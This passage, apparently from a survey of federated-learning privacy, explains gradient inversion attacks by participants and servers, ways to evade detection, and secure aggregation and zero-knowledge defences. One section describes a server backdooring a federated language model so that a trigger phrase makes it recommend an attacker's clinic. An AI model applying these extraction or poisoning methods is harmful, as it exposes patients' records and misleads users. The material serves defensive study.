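A participant can also break the protocol to learn about the others' data. Zhao and colleagues describe an early attack in which the attacker trains an image generator, using the shared model to check whether the images look like a category that only other participants hold. The attacker then gives these images wrong labels and trains on them, which causes the other participants to reveal more about the real category. The generator produces a typical example of the category rather than an actual record, but this is still a serious breach if the category is a single person, as in face recognition.

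Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) call such an attacker "maliciously curious" in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*. Poorly trained models leak more, so the attacker sends harmful updates to slow training and reconstructs images from the changes in the shared model. Because it doesn't know how the server combines updates, it tries several rules, including the average and imitations of the median and Krum, and keeps the one that best explains the observed change.

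They tested this with ten participants, each taking five local steps on batches of 100 images. The most effective harmful update was the gradient with its signs reversed. On handwritten digits, it cut the model's accuracy from 81.4 to 48.1 per cent and generally gave the most accurate reconstructions. An operator would probably notice such a large drop but might not suspect a privacy attack.

Robust aggregation sometimes made the leak worse. Krum selects a single update, so the attacker has fewer participants' data to separate, and it slows training. Even when the attacker sent no harmful updates, Krum reduced accuracy on digits from 82.0 to 59.2 per cent and made reconstruction easier than plain averaging. The median and two newer filters also made reconstruction easier. When the attacker poisoned training by reversing signs, the median protected privacy on images of clothing because it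 blocked the poisoning, while a filter called DnC improved accuracy but still let the attacker reconstruct more. Noise added by the participants also made the leak worse in the first 20 rounds because it slowed training, though strong noise hindered the attacker later.

Yue and colleagues report that a badly chosen defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 to 15 per cent. This supports their warning about combining defences, but the reconstructions were rough. At the start of training, the lowest average error per pixel on digits was 0.29. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, an all-black image would have an error of about 0.33, because most of each digit image is black. The attack may therefore have recovered the general look of the digits more than the details of particular images.

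### When a passive observer is a real threat

An honest-but-curious server is a serious threat when it sees one participant's update after a single step on a few records, as could happen with a phone that trains on a handful of messages. A hospital that takes hundreds of steps on thousands of large scans is much safer from reconstruction by the methods tested so far. Neither is necessarily safe from membership inference, which doesn't require the attacker to separate the records in a batch.

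A participant normally sees only averages of the others' updates, so it is less of a threat than a curious server. In a group of two, however, it can isolate the other participant's update and try every attack the server could. Both the server and participants can try again in every round, including early rounds, when the model leaks most. An attack that usually fails may still expose some people's records.

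Much of the protection also depends on settings that the server's operator typically chooses, including the batch size and the number of local steps. An operator that picks one local step on a small batch still follows the protocol, so the server counts as honest even though it receives the updates that are easiest to invert. Hospitals that rely on long local training for privacy should therefore fix these settings in their contract and check the training program they receive.

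## What a server can do by tampering with the model

A malicious server gains much more power by changing the model before sending it out than by watching updates. An update depends on the model as well as the data, so the server can influence what the update reveals by setting the parameters. It can choose parameters that let only one record in a batch activate a particular neuron. The division described earlier then recovers that record exactly, so a large batch no longer protects it.

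### Sorting records into bins

In 2022, Fowl and colleagues published an attack called Robbing the Fed, in which the server inserts an extra layer at the front of the network. Every neuron in this layer measures the same thing, such as an image's average brightness, but each has a different bias and so switches on at a different level. Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds respond to the same images, except for those whose brightness lies between the thresholds. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, give the formula for recovering an image that is alone in such a bin:

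image = difference between the weight gradients / difference between the bias gradients

The earlier batch has two records, (0.2, 0.7) with an error signal of 0.5 and (0.6, 0.1) with an error signal of 0.25. Their entries average 0.45 and 0.35. A neuron with a threshold of 0.3 responds to both records, so its weight gradient is (0.25, 0.375) and its bias gradient is 0.75. A neuron with a threshold of 0.4 responds only to the first record, so its weight gradient is (0.10, 0.35) and its bias gradient is 0.5. The weight gradients differ by (0.15, 0.025) and the bias gradients by 0.25. Dividing the first difference by the second gives (0.6, 0.1), which is the second record. This works only if the later layers treat both neurons alike, which the server can arrange because it sets those layers too.

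Two records in the same bin still hide each other. The server therefore estimates how brightness varies in the participants' data and spaces the thresholds so that every bin is equally likely. With M bins and B records, a record has a bin to itself with probability

(1 − 1/M)^(B − 1)

With 128 bins, this is 61 per cent for a batch of 64 records and 37 per cent for a batch of 128.

### Trap weights, magnified gradients and a secret decoder

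The "trap weights" attack by Boenisch and colleagues alters existing weights instead of adding a layer. The server gives half of each neuron's weights random positive values and the other half negative values of slightly larger magnitude. A given neuron then stays inactive for most records, so one that does activate has often responded to only one record. For example, a neuron with weights (1, −1.5) and no bias gives −0.85 for the first record above and 0.45 for the second, so only the second activates it. If the network begins with convolutional layers, which filter images for edges and patterns, the server can set the filters to pass each image through unchanged.

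This method works poorly on tables with few columns. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neuron can isolate a record only if a flat boundary separates it from all the others. If five patients have severity scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the table has no other column, a single threshold can separate only the patient with a 1 or the patient with a 5 from the rest. The paper proves that for several kinds of random data with a fixed number of columns, the share of records that such attacks can recover falls towards zero as the batch grows.

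In Wen and colleagues' attack, the server alters the last layer, which assigns records to classes. It sets this layer's weights to zero for every class but one, and adjusts the biases so that the model gives that class a very low probability. Suppose this probability is 0.001 for every record. A record that belongs to the class then sends a signal of 0.001 − 1 = −0.999 back through the network, while every other record sends 0.001. In a batch of 64 with one such record, the other 63 signals add up to only 0.063. The server can then reconstruct the record with the kind of pixel search that normally fails on large batches. If several records belong to the class, the server has to single one out by some feature, and it needs a good estimate of how that feature varies.

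SEER, an attack by Garov and colleagues, is harder to spot because the server doesn't set any parameters by hand. It trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, using similar data of its own. The decoder has two parts, d and r, and the training aims to

minimise ‖r(d(target's gradient)) − target‖² + α × sum of ‖d(other image's gradient)‖²

The second term trains d to reduce the gradients of every image except the target to almost nothing, and the first trains r to reconstruct the target from what remains. α sets the balance between the two terms. The target can be, for example, the darkest image in the batch. According to Wang and Li, SEER isolates its target more than 90 per cent of the time, even in batches of 512.

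The model must compare the images in a batch to respond differently to the darkest one. Wang and Li argue that SEER depends on batch normalisation for this, a step that subtracts the batch's average from each value inside the network. Many newer networks normalise each image separately, and federated systems often avoid batch normalisation because it works badly when participants' data differ. Wang and Li also expect several local training steps to overwrite the server's changes. These are plausible reasons to expect SEER to fail in many systems, but their paper doesn't test them.

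### Searching for the right thresholds

*Robbing the Fed* requires the server to know roughly how the data are distributed. In *Cutting Through Privacy*, the server instead finds suitable thresholds by trial and error over several rounds. It gives every neuron in the first layer the same random weights, which turn each record into a single score, and gives each neuron a different threshold. If two neighbouring neurons return the same gradients, no record's score lies between their thresholds, and the server stops searching there. If the gradients differ, the server places new thresholds inside that interval in the next round.

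Suppose three records have scores of 0.12, 0.40 and 0.43, and the layer has four neurons with thresholds at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In the first round, the server learns that some records fall between 0 and 0.25 and some between 0.25 and 0.5, but none above 0.5. In the second round, it places two thresholds in each occupied interval, at 0.08, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.42. The threshold at 0.42 separates 0.40 from 0.43, so each record is alone in its interval. The server recovers the record with the highest score by division, subtracts its contribution to recover the next, and so on.

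The subtraction works only if a record's error signal stays the same as the thresholds move. To keep it the same, the server sets the biases in the output layer to 10^25. These outweigh everything else in the layer's output, so the model assigns every class the same probability.

If there are at least as many neurons as records, the number of rounds is at most

log₂(W / (N × ε)) + 1, with the logarithm rounded up

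Here W is the width of the range of scores, N the number of neurons and ε the smallest gap the server wants to resolve. For a width of 1, a gap of one millionth and 1,000 neurons, this gives 11 rounds.

The attack recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet photographs from one batch in ten rounds. With a batch of 512, it recovered 36 per cent of the photographs after two rounds, 97 per cent after five and all of them after ten. Diana and colleagues also compared the attack with trap weights on 4,096 records of phone sensor data, each with 561 values. Both attacks used 1,000 neurons, and the table gives the share of records recovered exactly.

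| Rounds | Trap weights | Threshold search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 0.33% | 31.9% |
| 10 | 0.62% | 70.9% |
| 30 | 1.4% | 99.1% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 99.98% |

The threshold search requires the same participant to train on the same records in every round, which a hospital would often do but a phone that takes part only once would not. In a single round on a batch of 32 small images, trap weights recovered 67 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the threshold search.

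### Certifying that a record is genuine

In the example with three scores, the server doesn't know that each interval contains only one record. If two records are closer than ε, the attack returns a mixture of them that the server may mistake for a real record. People can usually recognise a garbled photograph, but a garbled row of census data may look normal.

Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) solve this in *No More Guessing* with a successor called VGIA, for "verifiable gradient inversion attack". The server randomly changes the last layer's weights in every round, which changes each record's error signal. For each interval, it adds up the records inside, each multiplied by its error signal. The size of this sum changes between rounds, and its proportions change too unless the interval contains only one record.

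For example, suppose the error signals of the two records above change from 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.4 and 0.3. An interval containing only the first record gives (0.10, 0.35) and then (0.08, 0.28), so both entries shrink by a fifth. An interval containing both records gives (0.25, 0.375) and then (0.26, 0.31), so the first entry grows and the second shrinks. In practice, the server also splits the interval between rounds. It then checks whether the old sum lies in the span of the new sums. If it does, every new interval that isn't empty contains exactly one record.

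The proof requires the records in an interval to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This is impossible if the interval contains more records than the table has columns, so the certificate is less reliable for narrow tables early in the search. Once the server has a record, it can also use the error signal to work out the correct answer the participant trained on, such as a person's income.

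The tests used a network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | Income, from Californian census records | All 2,048 records in 11 rounds |
| King County Housing | House prices | The participant's whole dataset in 10 or 11 rounds |
| HARUS | Physical activity, from phone sensors | Incomplete recovery because of rounding errors |
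| CIFAR-10 | The subject of a small image | The participant's whole dataset in 12 rounds |

On the census records, the older threshold search needed 20 rounds, even when the server knew the ideal value of ε. After four rounds, it had recovered nearly 1,000 real records and about 430 false ones, and the server couldn't tell them apart. VGIA produced no false records in this test.

VGIA assumes that the participant takes one gradient step on its entire dataset. In a separate test with 1,024 census records, it recovered 84 per cent of the records after 30 rounds when the participant took four local steps per round, but only 25 per cent with 40 steps. Up to a fifth of the records it accepted were false, so the certificate no longer held. These tests used a low learning rate of 0.0001, which keeps the model close to the version the server sent. The server often chooses the learning rate, so it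 could deliberately set a low one.

### Whether participants would notice

Du and colleagues consider a server that tampers with the model "over-assumed" in research, because participants could easily detect the changes. Wang and Li go further and argue that these attacks cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect, so they are not a serious threat in practice. Most of the attacks do leave obvious signs:

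| Attack | What the server changes | What a participant could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing the Fed | Adds a layer | An unexpected layer whose neurons all have the same weights |
| Trap weights | The first fully connected layer and any filters before it | Filters that pass images through unchanged |
| Magnified gradients | The last layer | One record's gradient far larger than the rest |
| SEER | The whole model, through training | Little in the parameters or gradients |
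| Threshold search | The first layer and the output biases | Identical weights and output biases of 10^25 |
| VGIA | The first layer and the layers after it | Identical weights in the first layer |

An inserted layer may fail even if nobody looks for it. Wang and Li note that standard software such as PyTorch reports an error or ignores the layer if the participant's own definition of the model doesn't include it. This protects only participants that have their own definition, and in the typical round described earlier, the server supplies the training program as well as the parameters.

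A participant can also check whether one record dominates its gradient. For each layer, it divides the largest gradient norm of any record in the batch by the sum of the other records' norms, and treats a result above 1 as suspicious. If one record has a norm of 10 and four others have norms of 1, the result is 2.5. In a test by Wang and Li, the attack by Wen and colleagues raised the highest value from 0.03 to infinity. Robbing the Fed left it close to 0, because that attack preserves many records instead of magnifying one.

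Wang and Li therefore propose a more general check. Before its real training begins, the participant takes five practice steps on 128 of its own examples. After each step, it records the mean, spread and largest absolute value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually target, and of the values that come out of any batch normalisation. It compares each new measurement with the earlier ones:

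z = (new value − earlier mean) / earlier standard deviation

A very large z suggests tampering, and the participant can then refuse to join the round. The check took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, though a phone would be slower.

The published evidence for this check is thin. The paper gives detection results for only one attack, by Wen and colleagues, on one type of network. In the tampered model, z reached almost 100 billion for the biases of the fully connected layers, while in an untampered model it stayed below 4,000 throughout training. But some other measurements of the tampered model, such as a z of 2,160 for the spread of its weights, fell within the untampered model's range. The paper reports no false alarm rate and no results for SEER, although the check monitors batch normalisation specifically to catch that attack.

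DRArmor, a check proposed by Nandi, Batista and colleagues (2025) in *Nosy Layers, Noisy Fixes*, looks for layers that contribute little to the model's predictions but still receive large gradients. They tested it with 200 participants against LoKI, an attack that inserts layers into the model and can extract 76 to 86 per cent of the training data in one round. DRArmor caught 91 per cent of the malicious cases and correctly cleared 89 per cent of the honest ones. If these rates apply to whole models and one in every 100 models a participant receives is tampered with, the participant would get about 12 false alarms for each real detection. DRArmor limits the harm of a false alarm by adding noise to the suspicious layers or removing them, so the participant can still take part.

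None of this shows that participants inspect models in practice, and VGIA's threat model assumes that they don't. A hospital could run such a check on its own computers, but most phone owners would have to rely on the app to do it. The company that runs the server often writes the app too. A check in the app could still help against an intruder who controls only the server.

A server that knows about a check can also try to avoid it. SEER shows this is possible: its training keeps the gradients of different images similar in size, so it passes the test for a dominant record. For the threshold search, the server could multiply each neuron's weights and bias by a different positive number. This would make the weights look different without changing the thresholds, though a participant could still notice that the weights were all proportional to one another. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient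 Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that its participant-side checks still worked when attackers customised their attacks to find data with particular properties. That result doesn't show whether the checks would detect an attack designed to evade them.

Wang and Li are probably right that avoiding detection makes an attack less powerful. SEER recovers one image from a batch, whereas the threshold search, which is much easier to detect, can recover them all. But even one scan per batch would be a serious breach for the patients concerned, particularly if the server could repeat the attack.

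### A server that plants a backdoor

A server can also tamper with the model to change how it responds to users. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) study a server that inserts advertising into a language model trained by several organisations. When a patient adds "Can you suggest a clinic?" to a medical question, the model answers the question and recommends a clinic the attacker chose. It answers other questions normally.

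The server waits until training is over, because further honest training would weaken the backdoor. It then fine-tunes the final model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with the advertisement. However, it has no access to the participants' data, and fine-tuning on different data can damage the model. Zhu and colleagues compared several substitutes for the participants' data on a medical dataset, using the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B and four participants. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the answers.

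| Examples the server used | Quality of ordinary answers, out of 10 | Advertisement appeared when triggered |
|---|---|---|
| None (no backdoor) | 7.69 | – |
| Written by a language model | 4.67 | 93% |
| From a different public medical dataset | 5.75 | 32% |
| The participants' own data | 7.47 | 95% |
| Reconstructed from updates | 7.41 | 95% |

To reconstruct examples, the server uses the gradient of the first attention layer to find words that the participants probably trained on, much as DAGER does. It doesn't need to recover their order. It gives the words to GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3, which writes plausible questions and answers around them, both with and without the advertisement. The server therefore uses a privacy attack to get the material for a poisoning attack. Using only 5 per cent of the updates was enough for a success rate of at least 90 per cent.

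Across four datasets covering medicine, mental health and law, the backdoor worked 95 to 100 per cent of the time when participants fine-tuned all of LLaMA's parameters. For Qwen3-8B, the range was 75 to 100 per cent. Success on LLaMA fell to between 72 and 75 per cent when participants used a smaller version of LoRA. When users reworded the request for a clinic, the models still gave the advertisement 84 to 92 per cent of the time.

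Zhu and colleagues tested four possible defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Clipping and light noise | Failed: the backdoor still worked 95 to 100% of the time |
| Secure aggregation | Failed: the backdoor still worked 98 to 100% of the time |
| Comparing the size of the last change with earlier ones | Detected the attack: the change was 2.4 to 2.9 times the usual size |
| Further training by the participant | Success fell from 95% to 42% after 40 steps and to 8% after 100 |

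The noise was far too weak for a meaningful privacy guarantee, but combined with clipping, it still cut the quality of the honest model's answers from 7.69 to 3.69. The size check worked when the server didn't try to hide. Zhu and colleagues expect that a server could evade it by limiting the size of its final change, but they didn't test this.

They also acknowledge that a malicious server may have simpler options, such as editing the model directly or adding hidden instructions when it answers users' questions. A hospital that runs its own copy of the model would avoid the hidden instructions, and could weaken the backdoor by training it for 100 steps on batches of five examples. Patients who use a chatbot on the attacker's server have neither protection.

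## Secure aggregation: summing updates without seeing them

Federated averaging uses only the weighted sum of the updates, so the server doesn't need to see any individual update. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server this sum and hides everything else. Most later versions build on the one that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) published in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They designed it for phones, which cannot contact one another directly and often disconnect partway through a round.

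### Masks that cancel

Suppose participants A, B and C hold the numbers 3, 5 and 4. They calculate modulo 100, adding or subtracting 100 until the result lies between 0 and 99. Each pair agrees on a random number, called a mask: 20 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 41 for B and C. In each pair, the participant whose letter comes first adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Participant | Input | Masks | Sent to the server |
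|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +20 + 7 | 30 |
| B | 5 | −20 + 41 | 26 |
| C | 4 | −7 − 41 | 56 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 112, which is 12 modulo 100 |

The server learns that the inputs add up to 12. It learns nothing about A's input from the 30 alone, because any input from 0 to 99 could have produced it and all the masks are equally likely.

A real update has many entries, and each needs its own mask. Exchanging lists of masks would take too much traffic, so each pair of participants agrees on a short secret instead. Both use it as the seed for a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a seed into a long list of random-looking numbers and always produces the same list from the same seed.

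Each pair can agree on a secret even though the server relays all their messages. They use Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which starts from two public numbers, such as 5 and 23. Participant A picks the private key 3 and publishes 5³ modulo 23, which is 10. Participant B picks 4 and publishes 5⁴ modulo 23, which is 4. A then calculates 4³ modulo 23 and B calculates 10⁴ modulo 23, and both get 18, their shared secret. The server sees only the published 10 and 4. Real systems use numbers so large that the server has no practical way to work out the secret from the published values.

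Participants must also convert their updates to whole numbers, and the modulus must be larger than the largest possible sum. With 1,024 participants and 16-bit numbers, each masked number takes 26 bits. For an update with about a million entries, a participant then transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection, including keys and other messages. The experiments in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) used a modulus of 2³² and capped each participant's weight at 256 in a group of 10, but at 64 in groups of 40 or 70.

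### When a participant disappears

Suppose C loses its connection after agreeing on masks but before sending its number. The server adds 30 and 26 and gets 56, although A's and B's inputs add up to 8. The extra 48 is the sum of the masks 7 and 41, which C would have subtracted.

A and B could send the server these masks, but one of them might also disconnect. So each participant splits its private key into shares in advance and gives one to every other participant, encrypted so the server cannot read it. Any group of at least t participants can reconstruct the key from their shares, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

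This technique is called Shamir's secret sharing. To hide the number 9 with t = 2, C draws a line that starts at height 9 with a random slope, say 4. It gives A the height after one step, 13, and B the height after two steps, 17. Together, A and B can work out that the line rises by 4 per step and started at 9. Either height alone fits every possible starting point. For larger values of t, participants use curves instead of lines, and do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number.

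Once the server has C's private key, it can recalculate the masks 7 and 41 and subtract them from 56 to get the correct sum of 8.

But C may only have been slow. If its 56 arrives after the server has learned the masks, the server can add 48 and get 104, or 4 modulo 100, which is C's input. A malicious server could learn C's input the same way by pretending that C had disconnected.

Each participant therefore adds a second mask of its own and distributes shares of that mask's seed too:

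number sent = input + own mask + masks shared with later participants − masks shared with earlier participants

If the second masks are 10, 60 and 33, the server receives 40, 86 and 89. If everyone stays, the participants reveal the second masks, and the server subtracts them to get 12. If C drops out, the others reveal A's and B's second masks and C's private key, and the server calculates 40 + 86 − 10 − 60 − 48 to get 8. If C's 89 arrives late, the server can remove the pairwise masks but is left with 37, which is C's input plus a mask the server doesn't know.

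Honest participants never reveal both the private key and the second mask of the same participant. A malicious server might try to get around this by telling some of them that C has disconnected and others that C is still there. Suppose c of the n participants collude with the server. The colluders reveal both kinds of share and the others only one, so the server collects at most n + c shares of C's two secrets. It needs t of each, so C is safe if

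2t > n + c

With 90 participants and 29 colluders, a threshold of 61 is enough, because twice the threshold (122) is more than the participants plus the colluders (119). The sum then includes at least 32 honest participants, and the protocol still works if 29 participants disconnect. To protect against a malicious server, the participants also sign a list of who is still present before they reveal any shares, which adds a fifth step to the protocol's usual four.

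### Reducing the cost

Participants who disconnect slow the server down because it has to regenerate every mask they shared with those who remain. If 100 of 1,000 participants disconnect, the server must regenerate 100 × 900 = 90,000 masks, each as long as an update. Bonawitz and colleagues measured the server's computing time with 1,000 participants and updates of 100,000 entries as 5 seconds when everyone stayed connected, 181 seconds when 10 per cent disconnected and 414 seconds when 30 per cent did.

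Participants can reduce this overhead by sharing masks with only some of the others, as in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell and colleagues, 2020). If each of 1,000 participants has 40 neighbours, the system needs about 20,000 pairwise masks instead of 499,500. However, if the participants form separate groups with no connections between them, the masks cancel within each group and the server learns each group's sum. Ma, Woods and colleagues calculate in *Flamingo* (2023) that the 2020 protocol can reveal the sums of two separate groups to a malicious server. Their example has 5,000 participants, of whom a fifth collude with the server and another fifth disconnect.

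Protocols before Flamingo repeat the whole setup in every training round, because if a participant disconnected once and kept the same private key, the server could remove its pairwise masks in every later round. In Flamingo, each pair of participants instead combines a long-term secret with the round number to produce a new seed, and the server learns only seeds for single rounds. A small group of randomly chosen participants, 60 in the main tests, helps the server remove the masks, and everyone else can leave after sending one message.

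*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) uses masks whose total can be computed from the sum of their seeds. In a toy version, each mask is its seed multiplied by 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Suppose A, B and C have the updates 3, 5 and 4 and pick the seeds 2, 5 and 9. Their masks are 14, 35 and 63, so they send 17, 40 and 67, which add up to 24. A committee of helpers uses secret sharing to give the server only the sum of the seeds, 16. The server multiplies this by 7 to get the total mask, 12, and subtracts it from 24 to get the sum of the updates, 12. Anyone could undo multiplication by 7, so the real masks rely on much harder mathematical problems. Participants who disconnect cause little trouble because no one else's mask depends on theirs.

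In *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026), each participant splits its update into shares for a committee instead of masking it. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives, and the server reconstructs the total from these sums. The table compares two pairs of protocols, and times are comparable only within a pair.

| Protocol | Communication steps per sum | Test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
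| Bell and colleagues | 6 | Full training on handwriting, 128 participants per round | About 3.5 hours |
| Flamingo | 3, after a one-time setup | The same | About 40 minutes |
| OPA | One message from each participant and helper | One sum of 100,000 updates with 100,000 entries each | 298 seconds |
| DisAgg | 3, including the exchange of keys | The same | 65 seconds |

Training with Flamingo took 1.4 times as long as training without protection. All these tests simulated the network, and the DisAgg comparison estimated transfer times from typical 5G speeds.

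DisAgg is faster largely because it shifts work to the committee. In the fastest configuration for a million participants and a million parameters, each committee member would have to download more than 12 gigabytes per round, compared with 32 megabytes in OPA. With a larger committee, DisAgg should still be three times as fast as OPA, and each member would download 269 megabytes, which is still a lot for a phone. DisAgg was slower than OPA in a test where the server waited for phones on 3G connections.

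*NFSA* (Zhou, 2026) removes another drawback of these committees, the need for the server to forward encrypted shares to them. Suppose a share is 37. The participant and the helper both derive 12 from a key they already have in common, and the participant sends the server only the remaining 25. The helper can later contribute its part without having received anything from the participant in that round. With 100 participants, this and related changes cut the helpers' communication by a factor of nearly 100. Like DisAgg, NFSA assumes that the server follows the protocol, whereas Flamingo and OPA also protect against malicious servers.

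### Adding encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption is another way to hide updates. Participants encrypt their updates, the server adds them in encrypted form, and the participants decrypt the result. The server doesn't even see the sum, which is an advantage over masking.

In the simplest version, all participants have the same private key. A single participant could pass it to the server, which could then decrypt every update it had stored. *BlindFL* (Gronberg, Saebo and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate key distributor, which creates new keys each round and releases the private key only after the participants have sent their updates. This makes it harder for participants to read one another's updates in transit, but a server that keeps copies of the updates can still decrypt them with the help of one accomplice. The masking protocol can tolerate nearly a third of the participants being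 accomplices.

Encryption also takes a lot of computation. BlindFL reduces it by having each participant send only part of its model. If a model has ten blocks of parameters and the server needs two copies of each from five participants, each participant encrypts four blocks instead of all ten. OPA's masks rely on similar mathematics, so tests of OPA give a rough idea of how long such cryptography takes. For updates with 100,000 entries, Mehmood and colleagues measured 28 seconds of computation per participant with OPA and 6 seconds with DisAgg. The server needed 211 seconds with OPA and 9 seconds with DisAgg.

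### What the server can still find out

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the server still receives their sum. If a word's entry in the sum is not zero, it reveals that someone in the group typed that word, though not who. The attack on film reviews and e-mails described earlier recovered whole sentences from averages of several participants' gradients. Ma and colleagues cite one study that found less leakage as the number of participants grew, and another that inferred the proportions of different labels in the combined data. The sum is therefore most revealing when it covers few participants and little data. Setting a minimum group size and adding noise to the sum both help reduce the leakage.

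A minimum group size gives little protection if the server can fill the group with fake participants (Sybils). While participants exchange keys, a malicious server can pose to one participant, C, as all the others. It then knows all of C's pairwise masks and holds all the shares of C's secrets, so it can recover C's update. To stop the server from impersonating real participants, Bonawitz and colleagues use a trusted register of public keys, in which each participant can register only its own key.

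The server may still be able to register fake participants, so someone has to check identities. This is easy for a few hospitals but difficult for phone systems without lasting identifiers. Flamingo limits the number of fakes in each round by choosing participants from a fixed list, using a public random number that the server doesn't control. If 10 per cent of the list is fake, a round of 1,000 participants will contain about 100 fakes, and the server cannot raise that to 999.

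*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes how the server can isolate one participant's update even in a large group of real participants. The server sends C the normal model and everyone else an altered one whose gradient is always zero, for example by setting the biases so low that the neurons never switch on. A and B then contribute 0 instead of 3 and 5. They still add their masks correctly, but the sum is now 4, which is C's update.

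This attack works with any number of participants and any secure aggregation protocol, and the server needs no prior knowledge of the data. In a less noticeable version, the server suppresses the other participants' gradients for only a few parameters, perhaps two out of millions. It alters the target's model so that these parameters have a non-zero gradient only if the target's data have a certain property, such as containing a particular record.

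The attack requires the server to send participants different models in the same round, so they can defeat it by checking that they all received the same one. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend such a check, and Flamingo can include one with almost no overhead. Each participant calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the model it received, and adds it to the seeds of its pairwise masks. If A and C have different models, A might add 7 while C subtracts 63. The masks then don't cancel, and the server gets a meaningless sum. But this check doesn't detect a tampered model that the server sends to everyone, such as one designed to sort records into bins.

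The server can also compare sums from different rounds. If A, B and C add up to 12 in one round and A and B add up to 8 in the next, C's update was probably about 4. This also works when the groups are the same size. Suppose the server picks A and B, then B and C, then A and C, and gets sums of 8, 9 and 7. A's update is (8 + 7 − 9) / 2 = 3, and the others follow by subtraction.

These calculations are accurate only if the updates barely change between rounds. That can happen late in training, or when a malicious server keeps sending the same model to participants who train on the same data each time. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the server picks a fixed share of N participants at random each round, it can almost certainly separate all their updates after N rounds, provided the updates stay the same. Phones in a very large system usually take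 part too rarely for this to work. Hospitals are more exposed, because they take part repeatedly and the group changes whenever one misses a round.

A scheme proposed by So and colleagues puts participants into fixed batches that always take part together. With batches of two, the server can learn the sum of a pair but never a single update. A participant has to sit out whenever another member of its batch is unavailable. Larger batches give more privacy, but fewer participants can take part in each round and training takes longer.

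### Hidden updates can be poisoned

Secure aggregation hides malicious updates just as well as honest ones. Suppose C sends an input of 54 instead of 4. With the original pairwise masks, the server receives 30, 26 and 6, which add up to 62. The 6 looks no more suspicious than C's earlier 56. Even if the server detects that 62 is too high, it cannot identify which participant caused it.

Because the server can't see individual updates, it can't clip them or use most forms of robust aggregation. The participants' software can clip updates before masking them, but an attacker who writes their update directly will skip that step. *SAFELearning* (2021) argues that testing the combined model is not a reliable substitute, because the server may have no suitable test data.

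Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that the server could discard an obviously wrong sum and repeat the round with different participants. They concede that the server might not notice an attacker who merely doubles its real update. Comparing sums with and without each suspect to find the attacker would undermine the protocol, because it would also reveal honest participants' updates.

A malicious participant can also prevent the server from getting any sum, for example by sending malformed messages that make other participants abort. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that still finishes in three steps under such attacks and can require participants to prove that their hidden updates are within a size limit. The limit restores some of the protection of clipping, but a harmful update within it still goes into the sum.

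## Checking updates that the server cannot see

The server has to sort the participants' values to take a median, and it has to measure the distances between their updates to run Krum. Secure aggregation gives it only a sum, so it can't do either. In the masking example, the server learned only that three inputs added up to 12. The inputs were 3, 5 and 4, which have a median of 4, but 1, 10 and 1 also add up to 12 and have a median of 1.

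Masking takes little computation because the masks cancel when the server adds the updates, but sorting doesn't cancel them. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL* that running most robust rules on hidden updates would require general-purpose secure computation, whose overhead they consider prohibitive. Removing that overhead would not fully solve the problem, because Krum outputs one participant's entire update, and the server would still receive it even if Krum ran on hidden updates.

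A limit on the norm of each update is easier to enforce while keeping the updates secret. Checking an update against the limit requires only that update, so its owner can run the check and prove the result to the server.

### Proving that a hidden update is short

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden value meets a condition and reveals nothing else about it. The participant starts by sending a commitment, a number that hides the value but prevents the participant from changing it later. A common type is

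commitment = G^value × H^random number

Suppose G is 2, H is 3 and all arithmetic is modulo 23. The value 3 with the random number 4 gives a commitment of 4, and the value 5 with the random number 2 gives 12. Multiplying the commitments gives 48, which is 2 modulo 23. This is also the commitment to the total value, 8, with the total random number, 6. The server can therefore compute a commitment to a sum without opening any of the individual commitments. Real systems use numbers so large that a participant has no practical way to find a second value that fits its commitment.

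To prove that the norm of an update x is at most B, a participant can use the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. It finds whole numbers a_1 to a_4 such that

B² = ‖x‖² + a_1² + a_2² + a_3² + a_4²

and proves that its committed numbers satisfy the equation. With a limit of 3, hospital B's update of (1, 2) passes because 9 = 5 + 2² + 0² + 0² + 0². Hospital A's update of (3, −4) has a squared norm of 25, so its four squares would have to add up to −16.

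A negative number cannot be a sum of squares in ordinary arithmetic, but the proofs use arithmetic modulo a large prime. Modulo 101, for example, −16 is the same as 85, which is 9² + 2², so hospital A could cheat. Participants must therefore also prove that their numbers are too small for the total to wrap around.

A proof about the committed update is useless if the participant sends something else. In the masking example, C could prove that its input of 4 is small and still add 50 to the masked number it sends. The participant therefore also has to prove that the masked number is the committed update plus the correct mask. The protocols differ most in how they prove this.

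RoFL adds proofs to an existing masking protocol and has participants commit to every entry of their updates separately. It can limit an update's norm or its largest entry. In *EIFFeL* (2021), participants split their updates and proofs into secret shares, which the other participants check. This allows almost any kind of check, but each participant handles shares of everyone's full update.

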